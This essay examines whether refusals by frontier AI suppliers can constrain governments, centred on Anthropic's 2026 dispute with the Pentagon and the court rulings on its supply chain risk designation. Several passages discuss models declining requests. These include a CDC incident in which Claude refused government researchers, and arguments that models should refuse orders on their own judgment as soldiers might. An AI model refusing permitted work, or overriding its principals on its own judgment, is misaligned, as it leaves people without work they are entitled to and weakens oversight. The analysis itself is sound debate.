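# Relying on concentrated AI firms to check government: the trade between state power and corporate power

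## What it takes for a supplier's refusal to limit a government

Governments buy much of their most advanced artificial intelligence from private companies. The best models come from a few frontier AI firms, which develop models at or near the highest level of capability available. These firms limit what customers may do with their models, and the limits can apply to an army or a police force as well as to a private customer. A company that supplies a state with AI therefore has some chance of constraining how the state uses it, for example in surveillance or war. Some writers want to preserve that chance as a check on government. Others object that it gives unelected executives control over public decisions. Both sides first need to know when a supplier's refusal actually leaves a government without the AI it wants.

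### How governments obtain AI, and where a supplier can refuse

A government usually starts by contracting with a developer. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions. The contract sets the price and terms, but the model also needs computers to run on. Often it runs on computers rented from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and users reach it through a programming interface (API). The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified work follow this pattern. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as providers of the computing environments in which the models run.

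A government can also run a model on its own machines. The simplest way is to use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters ("weights"). Anyone with enough computing power can then run it without the developer's continuing consent.

A supplier can refuse in the contract, by cutting off access, or through the model itself. In the contract, it refuses through its usage policy, the published or negotiated rules on what customers may do with its models. A red line is a use that the supplier says it will not permit for any customer. Such terms are easy to write but hard to enforce, since a supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. The customer can also bargain over them. The May 2026 agreements cover what the Pentagon called "lawful operational use", according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other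 5 tech companies*. One company nevertheless obtained language on human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

Cutting off access is a stronger step, but how well it works depends on who controls the computers running the model. If the model runs in the developer's own cloud, the developer can disable the account the same day. If it runs in another company's cloud, that company can also cut off access. If a copy runs on a government server with no outside connection, the supplier can withhold updates and support, but the copy keeps running.

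Developers also train models to decline certain requests. The model can then refuse without anyone at the company having to decide at the time, but this training covers only uses that the developer foresaw, and the model can judge a request only by the text it receives. Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for fewer refusals. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Customers using an open-weight model don't need to ask, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to refuse less.

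### When a refusal binds

A supplier's refusal is binding if it stops or seriously delays a government's use of AI because no adequate substitute is at hand. Leverage is the broader ability to change a government's conduct by withholding supply or threatening to do so. A refusal can bind only if the government has no adequate rival supplier, no adequate open-weight model, no substitute of its own, and no legal way to compel the supplier.

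A government's most obvious way around a supplier's refusal is to turn to the supplier's rivals, as the Pentagon did in 2026. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it signed up seven other companies for its classified networks (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX) and later added Oracle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would have been irresponsible to rely on one company, Newsmax reported. But a government has to clear a new supplier before using it for secret work. Newer entrants said that this clearance used to take 18 months or longer and now takes less than three, according to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. If so, a refusal now delays classified work for much less time than it once could have. The same reporting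 found Pentagon staff and contractors reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered superior. Substitutes can be more or less adequate, so a refusal can leave a government with worse tools without stopping it.

A government does not need a supplier's consent to keep using an open-weight model. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, concludes that open weights are an instrument of sovereign control for a state, since no vendor can withdraw a capability that the government already holds. This is legally and technically correct for a government with the weights on its own servers, but the weights it can get may not be good enough, and it may not trust where they came from. According to Grogan, the leading open reasoning models of early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions, and Michael has called for an "American alternative". Two of the companies in the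 May agreements, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, fit that aim, but TechSpot noted that Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed.

Building a model in-house is the slowest way for a government to get around a supplier's refusal. A state laboratory would have to compete with the companies for scarce engineers and chips, when Meta was rumoured to be offering individual engineers $100 million. For this reason, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt, in their Minnesota Law Review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, that a government project would win an all-out race at the frontier. A government that needs a model only for a narrow task may not need to win that race.

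Unlike an ordinary customer, a state can legally order a supplier to deliver. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of others. It is much less clear that the Act could override a usage policy or make a developer retrain a model to stop declining requests. A government that cannot compel a supplier can still punish it, for example with a supply chain risk designation, a US government finding that excludes a supplier's products from certain federal contracts on security grounds. The designation does not produce the missing service, but it makes refusing more damaging to the supplier, and other suppliers will notice.

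### The dilemma

A supplier's refusal limits a government when the government has no substitute, but the lack of a substitute also prevents the government from leaving. If only one company can supply what it needs, the government has to accept the company's limits on use, along with its prices, its mistakes and any less admirable conditions it sets. A government with ten possible suppliers can easily discipline any one of them, but it can just as easily ignore a refusal by buying from another.

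When a government depends on one supplier, that supplier has private power, meaning it can impose its decisions on people who cannot readily leave, contest or replace it. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) sees the greatest danger to rights where a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. A frontier AI firm whose refusal can limit a government meets the first two conditions almost by definition. Whether it meets the last two depends on its accountability, which is the duty to explain its decisions to others who can correct or punish them. Legitimacy is separate from accountability. It is the standing to make a decision that others have reason to accept, whether or not the decision is good, so a company could draw a sensible red line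 and still lack the standing to draw it for a whole country.

The dilemma is a little less strict than this, because a government can lack a substitute for a supplier even when private customers have one. Early in 2026 Anthropic's Claude was among the few models available in classified settings, while an ordinary business could choose among several good ones. Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon came largely from the slowness of security clearance. Such leverage is less dangerous to the public than a true monopoly, but it is also fragile, because the government can end it by clearing other models faster.

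### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms supply a market. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms. Ten firms with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000, five firms with 20% each give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a single firm gives 100² = 10,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share, so one firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while five firms that split half the market equally add only 500.

 

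Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. They presume a merger unlawful if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept these guidelines. A market of five equal firms has an index of 2,000 and is therefore highly concentrated, while a market of ten equal firms has an index of 1,000, well below the threshold.

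The index is a poor guide to a supplier's leverage because it is based on sales. A government facing a refusal needs to know how many suppliers can do a particular task on a particular network in a given time. A commercial market that scores 1,000 points may contain only one company with the right clearance.

A firm can also have market power without leverage over government, or political influence without market power. Market power is the ability to charge too much or deliver too little without losing customers. A chipmaker can have a great deal of it and still have little control over chips it has already sold. Political influence can grow from size alone, and a firm may use it to obtain a regulatory favour, meaning a rule, exemption, contract or lenient enforcement decision that benefits the firm and that officials grant because of its influence. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in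 which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at profit margins of about 1%. In this scenario, competition has removed the companies' market power, but they remain immensely powerful.

### The frontier market in 2026

Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the frontier, with xAI as a possible fourth. Four firms with equal market shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 2,500. Each of the four has had a plausible claim to the world's best model at some time in the past two or three years, so the lead has changed hands at least three times. The Pentagon's general-purpose portal, GenAI.mil, now uses models from three of them. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

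Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by about six months, while Grogan claims that they have already reached frontier performance. A central example for Grogan's claim is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier, so the example fits a short lag better than no lag.

Chips and cloud computing are more concentrated. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) reports that Nvidia held between 80% and 95% of the market for AI graphics processors. Those figures are about two years old, but even an 80% share adds 6,400 points to the index by itself. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the smallest chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft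 dominate cloud computing.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

If the model market were bound to end up with one or two firms, binding refusals would become common even if no one wanted them. A natural monopoly exists where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two, that is, where C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), with C the cost of producing a quantity Q. Narechania argued that machine learning fits this description. Because training a model is expensive but answering one more query is cheap, the average cost keeps falling as a firm grows. More users also supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users.

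Goldstein and Salib answer that training costs are small compared with the market they open up. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion in 2025 revenue. The textbook inequality still holds, because two firms that each spend $1 billion on training and share the $5 billion of running costs would spend $7 billion in total, while one firm would spend $6 billion. But the extra $1 billion is affordable, which is what matters for whether rivals survive.

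The essay's stronger argument is that a company can spend far less than the leaders and end up only slightly behind. It cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, and capability rises only slowly with computing power. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for V3, a better model, though critics note that this figure leaves out the research behind it. The essay also holds that progress now depends mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems with checkable answers, and that engineers can build those problems without data from a large user base.

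The main reply concerns the chips and cloud computing that AI models depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman had already warned that open models do nothing about oligopoly in these markets, where firms can use their position against the businesses that depend on them. Marciniak similarly notes that several available models may all rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Goldstein and Salib leave these markets out of their analysis and agree that these markets look substantially more concentrated, but they point to Google's own chips as a challenge to Nvidia.

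The two positions are compatible. If the essay is right about models, a developer acting alone can usually deny a government a capability only until another developer catches up, perhaps six months later. That delay could still be decisive in a war or before an election, and a slightly weaker model may fail at the task the government needs it for. A cloud company that refused to host any model for a given purpose could deny the capability for longer, because a government can replace a model much faster than it can replace a data centre.

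## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The Pentagon responded by trying to push Anthropic out of defence work, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. Much of the current argument about AI companies as a check on government depends on this case. It is also a fairly clean test of what a refusal achieves when rivals are ready to take the work.

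### The contract and the two red lines

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

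The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. For example, it let the Pentagon analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that attack without a human decision). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two prohibitions. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had ignored the policy, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

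### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one, so Anthropic was declining to provide the capability itself rather than trying to deny it to the military.

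On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order made the disputed clause general policy and left the Pentagon's negotiators much less room to grant Anthropic an exception.

Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, said that at a December meeting Anthropic had suggested the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering to relax its rule, but Michael described the offer as a demand for an approval role in operations. His worry is understandable, since a commander might not have time to call a supplier. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which Lin did not name. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection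 to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national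 security and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

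### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that same day. Hegseth's January order already required Pentagon AI contracts to allow any lawful use, so OpenAI had to rely on safeguards other than a contractual ban on lawful activities. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the terms. His account is not neutral, since he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer.

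Anthropic wanted the right to forbid two uses even if the law allowed them, but it could not enforce that ban inside a classified network. A safety layer, in the usual sense of the term, screens users' requests to a model and can block them. It can be used alongside a contract that permits all lawful uses. But the layer blocks only the uses someone has set it to block, so its value depends on whether the supplier or the Pentagon decides what it blocks.

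### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, in different courts. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a 2010 effort by Congress to protect military systems from tampering. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, and saw no reason to think that a company openly arguing about contract terms would turn to sabotage. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. It later argued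 instead that a future version might contain hidden changes, a risk Lin thought many other suppliers posed equally.

Regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for ordering contractors to end all business with the company. Lin said the Pentagon was still free to choose another vendor.

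The other challenge went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the judges weighed what they called a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

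Much of the difference comes from the wording of the second statute, FASCSA, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply bad intent, given the words around it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. They read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Training Claude not to do certain tasks therefore counted as manipulating it. The majority did not need to reject Lin's reading of § 3252 and did not do so, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes.

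### What the judges made of Claude's refusals

The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had declined requests from government users. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system built on Claude might therefore fail to engage when needed. He also cited the dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

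The refusals are rather weak evidence for the majority's concern. Steptoe describes them as involving researchers at one agency, which matches a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also examined. Staff there were using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the concern is reasonable, because developers can't predict every refusal their training will produce, and a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. It also applies to any other supplier whose models sometimes decline requests.

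Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant FASCSA to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

The statutes do not explain the courts' disagreement on free speech. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had acted against it. Lin found that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, while the appeals court saw no causal connection and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The majority treated the Pentagon's failure to give notice before acting as a harmless error, according to a legal note on Mondaq. It also cited urgency,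 since war with Iran began within days of the break, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such petitions, but Morse expects this one to succeed, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).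 The petition was still pending in late November.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban. Contractors can generally still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Even within defence work, the reach of the Pentagon's own ban is unclear. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply it broadly.

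On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The refusal he described is much broader than the one in Lin's findings, where Anthropic had conceded everything except its two red lines.

### Must suppliers now accept all lawful uses?

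Hegseth's January order makes accepting the Pentagon's terms a standard condition of selling it AI services. The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens his position, because a supplier that refuses may now lose subcontracting work for the Pentagon as well as its direct contract.

The rest of the federal government has moved in the other direction. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for many agencies, proposed a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have taken precedence over conflicting commercial terms, and the law firm Baker Botts concluded that it would override vendors' safety policies.

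Industry objected strongly, and in June GSA published a narrower version. The government's licence would cover only the purposes stated in each contract and the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA accepted comments until early August and does not appear to have issued a final clause since. A supplier can therefore still negotiate limits with a civilian agency, though the revised draft would require the supplier's models to follow the administration's "unbiased AI principles".

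### What the refusal changed

The clearest effect was that the Pentagon changed suppliers. As Hegseth had said, there were other vendors, and by May the Pentagon had signed up seven companies for classified work. The US military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. The switch took months, and during that time the Pentagon depended on a company it had called untrustworthy, but Anthropic did not use that dependence to extract a concession.

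The government, by contrast, had considerable leverage over Anthropic because it could threaten the company's sales to third parties. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic was large enough to carry on, and it completed a record-breaking stock market listing in November, but a smaller supplier might have had to give in.

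There is little evidence that the refusal changed what the government does. The Pentagon kept its demand for all lawful uses, and nothing in Lin's findings suggests that it gave up either of the uses Anthropic opposed. Michael's email of 4 March shows that the Pentagon was still exchanging draft wording with Anthropic after the break, but no agreement followed. One company obtained language on human oversight in the May agreements, which may have resulted from pressure Anthropic had created or from that company's own bargaining. GSA's retreat is a clearer change of terms, but it followed objections from across the industry and did not apply to the Pentagon.

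The government responded differently to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that is unusually good at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and according to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of these capabilities. The government seems to have been more willing to overlook its dispute with Anthropic when it wanted something that rivals could not easily supply. But defensive cybersecurity did not involve either of Anthropic's red lines, so officials could use Mythos without conceding anything on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

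## The view that powerful AI firms are a useful check on the state

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from obtaining AI, but many commentators thought the company was right to refuse. Some of their reasons support only a company's freedom to choose its customers, while others would also support an industry in which a few firms can deny a government something it wants. The case for AI firms as a check on the state combines arguments about force, the people who carry out orders, freedom of contract and the balance of power.

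### The state's monopoly of force

The most basic argument compares what a government and a company can do to a person:

1. A government can imprison or kill people, and they cannot opt out of its authority.
2. A company can overcharge or exclude people, but it has no lawful force to use against them.
3. Abuses backed by force are graver and harder to reverse.

Conclusion: it is safer for companies to be able to refuse a government than for a government to be able to command every company.

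The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, argues that AI could make this difference matter more. He expects AI to multiply whatever assets and authority people already have, and governments start with a monopoly of violence. He estimates that AI could watch all of America's 100 million CCTV cameras for about $30 billion a year. This assumes that a model processes one frame every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the units of data that AI companies charge for) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. Patel expects prices to keep falling tenfold each year, which would cut the cost to $300 million in two years. Until now governments have lacked the staff to watch so much footage. Much of this surveillance would also be legal, since US constitutional law gives little protection to data that people share with banks or phone companies.

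The second premise has not always been true. The British East India Company ruled India as a government, as the law professor Kristen Eichensehr notes in *Digital Switzerlands* (2019). Patel accepts a similar limit for AI, saying that if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he would not want it to be a private company.

### The loss of human refusal

Another argument starts from the fact that rulers need helpers:

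1. A government cannot carry out repression without the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials.
2. Some of them refuse when the orders are bad enough, and rulers have to allow for this.
3. AI systems could do the same work without refusing.

Conclusion: AI removes an old check on government, and a supplier that rules out certain uses can restore part of it.

Patel gives two Cold War examples. In 1989 East German border guards did not shoot at people crossing the Berlin Wall. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a missile warning station, broke protocol because he judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. Patel thinks the Soviet Union would otherwise probably have retaliated. That is hard to know, since Petrov's superiors might have doubted the warning too.

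Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* a month before the dispute peaked. In a passage quoted by Magee, he observes that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need humans to carry out their orders. According to The Decoder, his main worry about autonomous weapons was that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

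A company can only partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse orders. Thousands of soldiers decide separately when the order comes, and a government cannot easily bribe or threaten them all. A company's refusal depends on a handful of executives, who usually decide when they negotiate a contract. A model trained to decline certain orders is more like a soldier because it can refuse when the order is given. But copies of the same model will tend to respond alike, so their decisions are not independent as soldiers' decisions are.

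Patel himself puts more hope in the models than in the companies. He wants AI systems to have a robust sense of right and wrong, although he admits that what one person considers virtue, another may consider misalignment. He likes Amodei's suggestion that companies train their models on different written principles, or "constitutions", and let users choose among them. This would stop any one company from setting the morals of every AI system, but it would do less to restrain a government, which could choose the model that refuses the fewest of its requests.

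### The freedom to decline a contract

The argument from freedom of contract does not depend on how powerful AI becomes:

1. In a free society, people and companies may decline work that they think is wrong unless a law requires them to do it.
2. No law required Anthropic to supply AI for the two uses it opposed.

Conclusion: the government could take its business elsewhere, but it should not have punished Anthropic for declining.

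The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. He pointed out that the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's terms and then tried to change them. He answered the objection that citizens owe the military their support by saying that the social contract consists of the ordinary laws and the Constitution, which protect freedom of contract and conscience. He added that if the Pentagon found a law that compelled Anthropic to help, the company should obey it or accept punishment for civil disobedience.

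Alexander even preferred the Defense Production Act to a supply chain risk designation. To use the Act, the government would have to accept bad publicity and force unwilling scientists to work for it. He thought the system should work this way. His argument therefore lets the state overcome a refusal if it acts under a law and accepts the political damage.

The Pentagon answered that it wanted only lawful uses. Alexander doubted that this would protect anyone, because secrecy would keep Anthropic from challenging an illegal order in court. Patel doubted it because of how officials interpret the law. The National Security Agency once gathered practically every American phone record under a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" may in practice be accepting the government's secret reading of the law.

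### Wiblin's answers to the critics

Robert Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, answered critics who called Anthropic's defenders hypocritical, naive and undemocratic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had accused them of hypocrisy, saying that people who used to want government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has himself called for more government oversight, replied that it matters how a government uses its control. Someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

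The technology analyst Ben Thompson made the charge of naivety in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. As Wiblin summarises it, Thompson argued that no government will tolerate a private company with something as powerful as nuclear weapons, so Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin thought this might be a good prediction, but that it did not make the government's conduct acceptable. He also doubted that fear of private power explained that conduct. He argued that a government with that fear would have proposed rules for the whole industry and tried to stop AI designs from leaking to China. Instead, the government punished one company over a contract, although private power would be no safer in the hands of rivals that offered looser terms.

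When Wiblin recorded his answer on 25 March, he thought Anthropic might soon win a preliminary injunction, and Judge Lin granted one the next day. But Wiblin also hoped for a precedent that would protect the whole industry from economic coercion, and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling weighs against such protection. Thompson was at least right that refusing would be dangerous for the company.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, accused Anthropic of being undemocratic. He argued that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that elected leaders should make such decisions. Wiblin granted that this could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract. But he thought democracy also requires that a government not threaten to crush people to make them work on projects they oppose. He cited a YouGov/Economist poll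 in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use of their tools as wanted the military to use them however it liked.

Wiblin's answer is a good argument against compulsion, but a weaker argument that a company's limits should prevail when the government can't buy elsewhere. The poll shows that people liked the idea of restrictions in 2026, but it gives companies no mandate to set limits that the public might dislike.

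### Power against power

The argument that comes closest to favouring powerful firms for their own sake concerns the balance of power:

1. People with power tend to extend it until others are able to resist them.
2. Laws cannot provide enough resistance on their own, because governments interpret and enforce them.
3. Large AI firms have the means to resist a government, and sometimes a motive.

Conclusion: a society with such firms is safer from its government than a society without them.

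The classic source for the first premise is *Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison's defense of the separation of powers in the proposed US Constitution. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," and he wanted each branch of government to have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. An AI company may have the motives, but no constitution defines its role or its limits. Madison also hoped that a society with many different interests would be hard for any one group to dominate, which is a better argument for many AI firms than for a few.

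The economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of countervailing power also supports concentration. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that powerful organisations on the other side of the market often restrain large firms more than competitors do. Unions restrained large employers, for example, and retail chains restrained large manufacturers. By this reasoning, it takes a large seller to bargain with a buyer as large as the Pentagon. But Galbraith thought the restraint weakened when demand was high, because the two sides could then strike a deal and pass the cost on to others. A government and an AI company could similarly settle their differences at the public's expense.

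Eichensehr describes how technology companies came to see themselves as a counterweight to governments. In the mid-2000s, critics attacked them for helping governments abuse people. Yahoo, for example, had given China the email records of two dissidents who then went to prison. The companies began to resist foreign governments and, after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance, their own government. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has studied this resistance. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the industry should become a "trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland".

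Eichensehr takes this phrase to mean that the companies are on a par with governments and neutral between them. She thinks both claims are partly true. Some of the companies have more money than Switzerland and as many users as China has people. But the companies have no territory or sovereignty, and governments can compel them wherever they operate. She contrasts them with military contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which serve a government and are therefore not neutral.

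Frontier AI firms that supply the Pentagon don't fit this picture well. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published during the dispute, Amodei stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic was claiming the right to set terms for its own government without claiming to be neutral.

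Eichensehr does not conclude that the companies' role is good. A company can shield its users from a government, but it also adds another layer of power over them. Users can leave, though with considerable inconvenience, and most have no vote in how the company is run. She also warns that companies that once colluded with governments could easily do so again.

### A right to refuse and a market in which refusal binds

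A person can defend Anthropic's right to refuse without wanting the refusal to stop the government. The right would be just as valid if the Pentagon had a hundred other suppliers. It is a much stronger claim that society should want so few adequate suppliers that one firm's refusal can stop the government. Most of Anthropic's defenders do not make that claim, and several of their arguments depend on it being false.

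Alexander allows that the dispute might be a national security matter if there were no other AI companies, but there are. He would have preferred the Pentagon to cancel the contract and use OpenAI or Google, or Grok if they refused too. If that left it with worse technology, he wrote, officials should ask why capable people would not work with them. This would be a real check on the state, but it would come from many people refusing separately and would not require a dominant firm. Wiblin also accepts that the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere.

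Patel rejects the stronger claim more directly. He praises Anthropic's refusal but says he would probably have turned down the deal if he had been defence secretary. He imagines a Democratic administration that relies on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites while Musk reserves the right to cancel the service if he decides that Congress has not authorised a war. Patel thinks no military can give a company a "kill switch" over technology it depends on, even if the clause sounds reasonable. He defends private control of AI because he expects many competing companies at each layer of the supply chain.

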